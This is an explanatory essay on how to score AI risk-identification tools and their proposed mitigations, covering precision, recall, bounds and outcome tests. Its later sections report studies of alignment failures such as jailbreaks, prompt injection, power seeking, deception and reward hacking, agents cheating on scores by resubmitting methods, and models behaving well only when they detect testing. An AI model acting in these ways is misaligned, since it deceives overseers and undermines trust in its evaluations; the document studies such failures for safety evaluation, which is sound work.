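Students with ChatGPT accepted more real threats and more bogus ones than students without it. Among students with a diagram, ChatGPT raised F1 slightly but reduced the number of correct decisions. Accepting all 20 threats without reading them would give an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than either group with a diagram scored. All the students who used ChatGPT took the first advice it gave, which may explain some of the false positives.

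The pilot had only about ten students per group, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect. The full experiment, summarised in Mbaka's (2025) slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*, found that having a diagram or a language model was no better than having neither, and that having both was no better than having one. So neither the apparent benefit nor the apparent harm in the pilot is reliable. The pilot is more useful as a warning that people accept bogus threats even without a model's advice, since the students with no help accepted about 3 in 10.

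People's opinions of the help they receive are also a poor substitute for checking whether it is correct. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Students who also had a second type of diagram considered data flow diagrams more useful, but the data flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well they judged the threats. When considering a model for screening job applicants, 74 percent of 50 developers preferred RiskRAG's report to the original model card. That is a good sign for the tool, but it doesn't show that the extra risks in the report were valid.

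A tool can also waste time by exaggerating a real risk. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested language models on rating how urgently companies should respond to known software vulnerabilities. Every model overstated the urgency more often than it understated it. Ordinary precision would count the overrated vulnerabilities as correct finds, even if a company dropped more important work to fix them.

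### Judging a sample of unlisted risks

The most direct remedy is to check some of the unlisted risks. If q is the share of a random sample that judges consider valid, then:

- Estimated precision = (matched risks + q × unlisted risks) / all reported risks

System A in the earlier example has 12 matched risks and 18 unlisted ones. If judges check 9 of the unlisted risks and accept 6, then about 12 of the 18 should be valid. The estimated precision is (12 + 12) / 30 = 0.80, which matches its true precision, but a sample of 9 is too small to rely on. Even with 100 outputs, as in *Tree-of-Concerns*, the 95 percent interval for a result of 67 percent runs from about 57 to 75 percent.

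Sampling can also show that most unexpected findings are wrong. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) studied "skills", packages that extend what an AI agent can do, and looked for pairs that are safe separately but risky together. Pattern-matching software flagged 22.25 percent of pairs as risky. The researchers then had two language models and a person judge 200 sampled cases, scaled up the results for each group in the sample, and estimated that at most 6.78 percent of pairs were risky. An evaluator who assumed that most unlisted findings are valid, as in *Tree-of-Concerns*, would have been badly wrong here.

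The two language models agreed on 159 of the 200 cases, and the person upheld their verdict every time. If that held elsewhere, people could save a lot of work by checking mainly the cases where models disagree. But the person was auditing the models' verdicts and may have deferred to some of them. The person also found no valid cases among the 143 that both models rejected, but the true share of valid cases in that group could still be about 2 percent, which matters if such cases make up most of the findings.

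The sample also has to include every kind of risk. Lambros and Wilson tested how well language models categorised AI incidents, using 323 hand checks to measure precision and 1,200 reviewed incidents to measure recall. All 323 checks were on security incidents, so they had to start from an assumed precision of 0.50 for other AI harms. Similarly, an evaluator who checks only the hiring tool's unlisted security risks does not learn whether its unlisted discrimination risks are valid.

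Judging a sample of the reported risks corrects precision but doesn't reveal the risks that no tool reported. To measure recall, the evaluator still needs pooling or an estimate from the overlap between searches, and both methods have weaknesses.

### Recall at a fixed length

Another remedy is to ask every tool for the same number of risks, most important first, and report the share of the reference list that appears in the first 10 or 20. This stops tools from gaining recall by writing longer lists, and it shows how much of the reference list a busy reader would see. The evaluator should merge duplicates before counting and report results at several lengths, since one tool may do better over the first 10 risks and another over the first 30.

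The limit has to apply to the number of reported risks. In RiskRAG, k limits the number of retrieved cards, and retrieving 15 cards produces a list more than twice as long as retrieving 5, so its recall at k = 15 isn't an example of this measure.

Comparing lists at a fixed length gives no credit for valid unlisted risks, which take up places just as false ones do. It also doesn't correct for a reference list full of obvious risks. If System A's 30 risks are in no particular order, its first 12 would contain about 4.8 listed risks, for a recall of 0.24. System B's 12 risks have a measured recall of 0.50. Yet the two sets of 12 contain about the same number of valid risks, 9.6 on average for A and 10 for B.

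This measure is most useful when evaluators also check whether unlisted risks are valid. An evaluator who can judge only 12 risks per tool could judge the first 12 from each and report how many are valid, whether or not they are on the reference list.

### Bounds instead of a single F1

When nobody can check the unlisted risks, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest F1 that the evidence allows. The lowest assumes that every unlisted risk is false, and the highest assumes that every one is valid. The evaluator also has to limit the total number of true risks, because otherwise the tool could have missed any number of them and the lower bound would be zero.

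Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example thinks there are at most 50 true risks. The lower bound on System A's F1 is then 2 × 12 / (30 + 50) = 0.30. The upper bound is 2 × 30 / (30 + 38) = 0.88, which applies if all 30 reported risks are valid and there are only 38 true risks (the 20 on the list and A's 18 unlisted ones).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 if unlisted risks count as false | 0.48 | 0.63 |
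| Bounds before judging unlisted risks | 0.30 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| Bounds after judging all of them | 0.60 to 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| True F1 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Before anyone judges the unlisted risks, the ranges overlap too much to show which system is better, but reporting them is still more accurate than reporting 0.48 and 0.63. The judges then find that 12 of A's 18 unlisted risks are valid and none of B's 2 are, so there are at least 32 true risks. The ranges no longer overlap, and A is ahead even though the evaluator still doesn't know the total number of true risks.

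If the reference list is a random sample of the true risks, the evaluator can narrow these bounds. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows how to estimate any score based on the counts of true and false positives and negatives, with limits on the error. The method needs an estimate of the share of unlabelled items that are positive. That share is hard to estimate in free listing, because the unlabelled items include risks that nobody has written down. The random-sample assumption is also doubtful for most lists of risks.

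### Settling the dispute in a given evaluation

Before judging any unlisted risks, an evaluator can work out how many would have to be valid to change the ranking. If both of System B's unlisted risks are false, and every true risk is either on the list or reported by one of the systems, System A has the higher F1 when at least 4 of its 18 unlisted risks are valid. If both of B's are valid and A didn't report them, A needs 6. Neither threshold rises if there are also true risks that both systems missed. If the judges accept 12 of A's unlisted risks, treating unlisted risks as false alarms clearly gives the wrong winner. If they accept 4 or 5, the ranking is too close to depend on, and the evaluator should report both orders.

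The check is only convincing if the judges reject invalid risks. They should not know which tool reported each risk, and they should use a definition of "valid" that the evaluator wrote before seeing the results. The evaluator can mix in some listed risks and some deliberately false ones, like the bogus threats in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot. If the judges accept most of the false ones, their approval of the unlisted risks is weak evidence that those risks are valid. If they reject the false ones but accept most of the unlisted risks, the accepted risks should no longer be considered false alarms. If they reject most of the unlisted risks too, the developer can no longer blame low precision on an incomplete list.

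The evaluator should also time each judgement. If users need 10 minutes to dismiss each false risk, they spend an hour on System A's 6 and 20 minutes on System B's 2, but A also finds 14 more valid risks. A company worried about discrimination in its hiring tool would probably accept the extra 40 minutes, but a team that has to review hundreds of such lists every week might not, especially if most of the additional risks are minor.

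Some unlisted risks can't be confirmed or ruled out before launch. For example, nobody can test in advance whether applicants will change how they write their CVs once they learn how the tool ranks them. The evaluator can report these risks separately and leave them out of the false alarm count until there is evidence about them.

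## How proposed mitigations are scored

Once a developer knows that the hiring tool ranks applicants with career breaks too low, they have to decide what to do about it. Many risk identification tools suggest a remedy for each risk, but checking a remedy is much harder than suggesting one. Narayanan and Vishwakarma (2024), in *GUARD-D-LLM*, describe an early tool that uses thirty language model agents to look for risks and then recommends measures against each risk. They acknowledge that the tool can't evaluate whether those measures would help.

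An evaluator could write a reference list of remedies and calculate recall against it, as with risks. This works poorly because remedies are often alternatives. To fix the career-break problem, the company could hide employment dates from the scoring model, retrain the model on different data, or have a recruiter read every application from someone with a break. If hiding the dates solves the problem, the company doesn't need the other two remedies. Yet a tool that recommends only hiding the dates would have a recall of 1/3, while a tool that lists all three remedies without identifying the best one would have a recall of 1.

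A remedy can also match the reference and still fail. Suppose the experts and the tool both recommend hiding the dates, but the model can still detect a career break from other details, such as a short list of jobs for someone who graduated 20 years ago. Recall would be perfect even though the ranking had hardly changed. Experts can list a risk if the system could cause that harm, but to list a remedy they must predict that it would reduce the harm in a version of the system that nobody has built yet.

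### Finding a risk and fixing it

A tool can't fix a risk it hasn't found, so a mitigation score depends on which risks go into the denominator:

- Conditional score = risks found and adequately mitigated / risks found
- End-to-end score = risks found and adequately mitigated / all risks

The end-to-end score equals recall multiplied by the conditional score. Suppose a system has 20 risks and an evaluator tests two tools on it:

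| | Risks found | Adequately mitigated | Recall | Conditional score | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 12 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| System B | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A company that relies on the tool alone should prefer System A, because it leaves 11 risks without an adequate remedy, while System B leaves 15. System B might be preferable if the company already has a good list of risks and only wants remedies.

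However, System B's perfect conditional score is weak evidence that it writes better remedies, because its five risks may have had obvious fixes. If all five are among the 12 that System A found, A could have mitigated as few as 2 of them or as many as 5. If it mitigated all 5, the tools did equally well on those five, and A's lower conditional score comes entirely from risks that B didn't find. An evaluator can check this by comparing the tools only on the risks that both found. A better test is to give both tools the same 20 risks and ask for a remedy for each.

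An incomplete list of risks makes the end-to-end score too high, as it does relative recall, but it doesn't change the ratio between two tools' scores as long as neither tool found any of the missing risks.

The conditional and end-to-end scores both depend on what the evaluator accepts as "adequate". Evaluators can match a remedy to a reference, rate it against a rubric, ask experts whether they would accept it, or apply it and measure whether the harm falls. These methods can give quite different results for the same remedy.

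### Matching a reference remedy

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) use matching on a large scale in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*. Their benchmark, CyberTeam, covers 30 tasks performed by blue teams, the groups that defend organisations against cyberattacks. The tasks range from identifying an attacker to recommending a response, and the reference answers come from 23 sources of threat data.

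For three of the five response tasks, including the choice of a response plan (a "playbook") and of a tool for patching a vulnerability, the score is a hit rate:

- Hit@10 = cases with at least one reference answer among the model's top 10 suggestions / all cases

Hit@10 allows for alternative mitigations because only one of a model's ten suggestions has to match. But it is lenient. If each suggestion had an independent 30 percent chance of matching, a list of ten would contain at least one match 97 percent of the time. Using CyberTeam's standard workflow, GPT-5.1 scored 98.2 percent on patching tools. That is excellent for someone who will look through ten suggestions and can recognise the right one. The score doesn't show how often the top suggestion is right or how many of the other nine would waste the defender's time.

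When a model proposes changes to security settings, CyberTeam scores the answer by comparing the meaning of its words with those in a reference answer. Like other similarity scores, this can give a high score to advice that is the opposite of the reference.

CyberTeam scores code patches differently, by running them and calculating the share of software tests they pass. This is much closer to measuring whether a patch works. GPT-5.1 scored 88.7 percent. An average can still mislead, because a patch that passes nine of ten tests may fail the only one that checks whether an attacker can get in.

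CyberTeam also provides some evidence for separating conditional from end-to-end scores. When Meng and colleagues removed the step that extracts the names of attackers, malware and vulnerabilities from a report, GPT-5.1's hit rate on playbooks fell from 92.7 to 73.4 percent. The model now had worse information about the threat. Someone who saw only the lower score might try to improve how the model writes remedies, when the problem was in identifying what needed one.

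### Rating a remedy against a rubric

A rubric doesn't need a reference answer. The evaluator asks the same questions about every remedy, for example:

- Relevance: does it act on the cause of this risk?
- Specificity: does it say who should change what?
- Feasibility: can this company do it with the staff, data and legal powers it has?
- Side effects: what could it make worse?

The proposed mitigation "Monitor the hiring tool for bias" is relevant and feasible but not specific. "Delete all dates from every CV" is specific and easy to implement, but it would remove the information the tool needs to assess whether an applicant's experience is recent.

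Adding up the ratings can hide a serious defect. Suppose each of the four questions is worth up to 2 points, and a remedy with no important side effects gets 2 on the last one. Deleting all dates might get 2 on each of the first three questions and 0 for side effects, for a total of 6. Having a recruiter reread rejected applications from people with career breaks might get 1, 2, 1 and 2, which is also 6, although deleting the dates may do more harm than good. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring a minimum score on each question or by publishing the four ratings separately.

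Scorers can also easily mistake specificity for effectiveness. Meng and colleagues criticise a model for giving only vague advice about a vulnerability in MOVEit, a file transfer program. The advice, to "apply vendor patches and monitor suspicious traffic", does leave an analyst to look up the details. But installing the vendor's patch is normally the most important response to a known vulnerability, so a long and detailed answer that left it out would be worse.

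*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much a rating can depend on the format of an answer. The study is now of historical interest because it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used risk analyses from the Italian security company in Esposito and Palagiano's earlier work and set aside 58 scenarios for testing. Three reviewers marked each analysis as "actionable" if a reader could use it to understand the threat and act. "Retrieval" in the table means the model could look up relevant laws and standards.

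| Who wrote the analysis | F1 | Rated actionable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 92% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 0.63 | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 0.64 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0% |
| Human experts | 0.89 | 0% |

The two most accurate sources, the human experts and the fine-tuned model, never produced an actionable analysis. Esposito and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are best for accuracy and base models for actionability. A simpler explanation for the fine-tuned model's result is that they had trained it to reply in a structured format that links each scenario to official codes. In their sample analysis, an untested login system gets the code for "untested software applications" and no recommendation. If the human experts filled in the same kind of form, their score of zero is weak evidence about whether they knew what to do.

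The reviewers also gave each language model the same score for being actionable as for being comprehensive, so they may not have judged the two qualities separately. A clear recommendation is only useful if the threat is real, and GPT-4's precision of 0.57 means that more than two in five of the threats and vulnerabilities it reported were wrong. Esposito and colleagues leave the effectiveness of the countermeasures to future work, so the 92 percent only shows that reviewers thought they could act on GPT-4's analyses.

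### What experts accept

Experts can also accept or reject an output as a whole instead of giving it separate ratings. For CyberTeam, three security analysts did this with the outputs of five models. The table compares the average acceptance rates with the hit rates for the same tasks, in percent.

| Model | Playbooks, matched | Playbooks, accepted | Patching tools, matched | Patching tools, accepted |
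|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.7 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.3 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 61.2 |
| Lily-Cybersecurity-7B | 67.2 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 71.4 |

The two methods agree on the top two models but rank the other three in reverse order on both tasks. Lily, a small model for security work, had the fewest matches of the five, but the analysts accepted its answers more often than those of Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. Meng and colleagues conclude that stronger general-purpose models consistently do better with the analysts and that smaller or specialised ones are less reliable. That broadly holds for the other stages of the work but doesn't fit Lily's results on responses.

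Lily may have recommended sound remedies that the reference answers lacked, or its answers may have sounded convincing to analysts without being any better. The acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations. The differences on playbooks are also small, at 3 points between Lily and Llama 4 Scout, and the paper doesn't report how many outputs the analysts judged. The 10-point gap between Lily and Qwen3 on patching tools is harder to dismiss, but the analysts' acceptance rates for each of these models varied by 4 or 5 points.

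Analysts' acceptance of proposed mitigations is a reasonable test of whether a tool would fit into a team's work, because analysts ignore advice they don't believe, but it is a weaker test of whether the advice is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that research by AI agents could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. They argue that this is most likely in tasks that are hard to supervise, and judging an untried mitigation is often such a task.

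An evaluator can check whether the remedies experts accept are effective by testing a random sample of them. If experts accept 85 of 100 remedies, and 14 of 20 sampled from those 85 work, then about 60 of the 100 are both acceptable and effective. Also testing a few rejected remedies would show whether the experts are turning down effective ones.

### Estimating how much risk a remedy removes

Experts can also estimate the size of a remedy's effect. BenchRisk does this for AI benchmarks, which can mislead the people who rely on them. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which they could fail, along with 196 mitigations. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, which is a deliberate worst case. Each mitigation cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by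 a share that experts estimate. The score for a mitigation is the risk it removes:

- Risk = severity × likelihood
- Points = risk before mitigation − risk after mitigation

For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. McGregor and colleagues give this failure a severity of 0.8. With a starting likelihood of 1, the initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The AILuminate benchmark restricts how often developers can run it. The experts estimate that this restriction cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and leaves the severity unchanged. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate receives 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points, which the paper rounds to 0.6.

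This method handles alternative remedies well. Another failure occurs when developers build the benchmark's answers or its grading program into the system under test. AILuminate keeps its grader private, which earns it 0.7 points. WinoGrande, a benchmark of language understanding, earns 0.8 points because it uses a simple list of correct answers that nobody has a legitimate reason to build into a system. If a reference list had included only one of these remedies, the other benchmark would have scored zero.

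The method also accounts for mitigations already in place. Suppose a second mitigation would halve the likelihood that developers tune their models to the benchmark. Alone, it would lower that likelihood from 0.8 to 0.4, but after AILuminate's restriction it would lower it only from 0.24 to 0.12. This calculation assumes that the second mitigation still halves the remaining likelihood, but it may add nothing if both mitigations stop the same developers.

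The main weakness is that nobody has measured how much each mitigation reduces risk. If restricting access reduced the likelihood by 0.3 instead of 0.7, AILuminate should have received 0.24 points, less than half of what it got. The paper reports moderate agreement (kappa 0.53) among five of its authors who separately scored one benchmark, but they were judging whether that benchmark had adopted each mitigation. Agreement on how much each mitigation helps could easily be lower. The points are useful for deciding what to fix first, as long as people treat them as estimates and replace them when there is better evidence.

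### Testing whether the harm falls

The most convincing evidence comes from applying the remedy. For the career-break problem, the company could write 200 pairs of CVs, identical except for a break in one, and count how often the tool ranks the CV with the break lower. If this happens in 60 percent of pairs before the company hides employment dates and 12 percent afterwards, the remedy has removed 80 percent of the problem on this test. The company should use the same pairs both times, and run them again without the remedy to see how much the results vary by chance.

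Researchers already test remedies for misbehaviour by language models in this way. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that retrains models to fix safety failures, and they score it by how far the failure rates fall. The most detailed study so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. A version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The longer title is the better description, because the study covers only ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

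| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request hidden in an adversarial prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
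| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. They could see the scores but not the test questions.

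Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

- Closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap to 1.00. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 0.60 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 0.40 but a geometric mean of 0. This is sensible because a remedy for one style of jailbreak may do nothing about another. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

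The researchers then checked the results in three other ways. For all ten failures, the model retrained with the top method beat the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. The Petri result is the most persuasive because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which method to audit, but hadn't used Petri to choose anything.

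A significant improvement can still leave most of a failure in place. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The fraction of the gap closed also doesn't show how common the failure was before the mitigation. Cutting a failure rate from 20 to 10 percent and cutting one from 2 to 1 percent both close half of the gap, but the first prevents ten times as many failures. An evaluator should therefore publish the failure rates before and after the mitigation as well as the fraction.

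### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This is weaker evidence about the relative abilities of people and agents than it may seem, because the agents could revise their ideas after every result, while the human researchers couldn't revise theirs after submitting them. An experienced researcher who found that an idea damaged the model's other abilities would normally change it and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on those abilities and scored above zero.

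The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while humans proposed about four ideas per failure. If all the methods for a failure were equally good and chance varied each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would score about 8 points too high on average, and the best of four about 3 points too high. The agents' lead is probably not all luck, since their methods also passed the later tests, but rescoring the winning method several times would have made the comparison fairer.

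The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest having agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than treating the result as a direct comparison. That seems a fair reading, particularly as an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers paid their human participants $150. The study provides much less evidence on whether agents could replace the people who decide which failures to measure.

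### Harms that the test leaves out

An outcome test can score a remedy only if someone can reproduce the failure. A company can test in an afternoon whether its hiring software penalizes career breaks, but it can't easily test whether recruiters will lose the ability to judge applications after relying on the software's scores for five years. If evaluators give credit only for tested remedies, risk-identification tools will score best by concentrating on risks that are easy to test, which aren't necessarily the serious ones.

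Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so a single test could take longer than an entire search in their study. Success on a benchmark may also be temporary. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that nobody tested whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

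A remedy can also cause new harm. The simplest way to stop a model from answering dangerous questions is to make it refuse nearly everything, and that model would get a perfect score on a test that contains only dangerous questions. Researchers therefore usually check for side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested. A model that recognises tests might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

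In one of these experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, working on all ten failures together because fixing one can worsen another. The researchers rejected any method that made any failure significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best method scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is a much stronger result than an improvement on one failure would be, because exchanging one problem for another would have lowered the score.

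Side-effect checks can be lenient. In the main experiments, a method failed only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the new model's score was entirely below the old model's interval. On a test with 500 questions, a model that originally got 60 percent right could lose 8 percentage points and still pass. An evaluator who considers a loss of 3 points unacceptable would need a much larger test or a stricter rule.

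NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench takes a similar approach to side effects. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it combines evaluations, shared definitions of risks and further training to reduce those risks. NVIDIA says developers can use it for tasks ranging from finding weaknesses to measuring the effects of mitigations. A related index from the company Artificial Analysis tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so developers can check whether stronger safeguards make a model less useful. The launch report gives no results and no formula for comparing a model before and after mitigation, so it is too early to say how well the suite measures improvement.

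It is right to test a safeguard on both harmful and legitimate requests, but the two rates need to be weighted by how common each kind of request is. Suppose a safeguard reduces the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 20 to 5 percent, and increases the share of legitimate requests it refuses from 2 to 8 percent. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the safeguard prevents 15 harmful answers and causes 594 unnecessary refusals. It would be worth using if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they were only rude.

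Checking for side effects can show whether a remedy causes new harm, but only for the kinds of harm the evaluator thought to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may damage abilities they didn't test. Open-ended audits like Petri widen the search, and monitoring after launch widens it further. None of this helps with a failure that nobody can reproduce. For those risks, expert judgement is still the best evidence available before launch, and the evaluator can ask for a remedy that includes a way to find out later whether it worked. For example, a plan to stop recruiters from deferring to the score might include hiding it on a few applications each month and tracking whether their decisions get worse.

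Evaluators should report tested and untested mitigations separately. Suppose 4 of System A's 9 adequate mitigations have passed an outcome test and the other 5 have only expert approval. System A's end-to-end score is then 0.20 counting only the tested mitigations, and it reaches 0.45 only if the experts are right about all 5 of the others.
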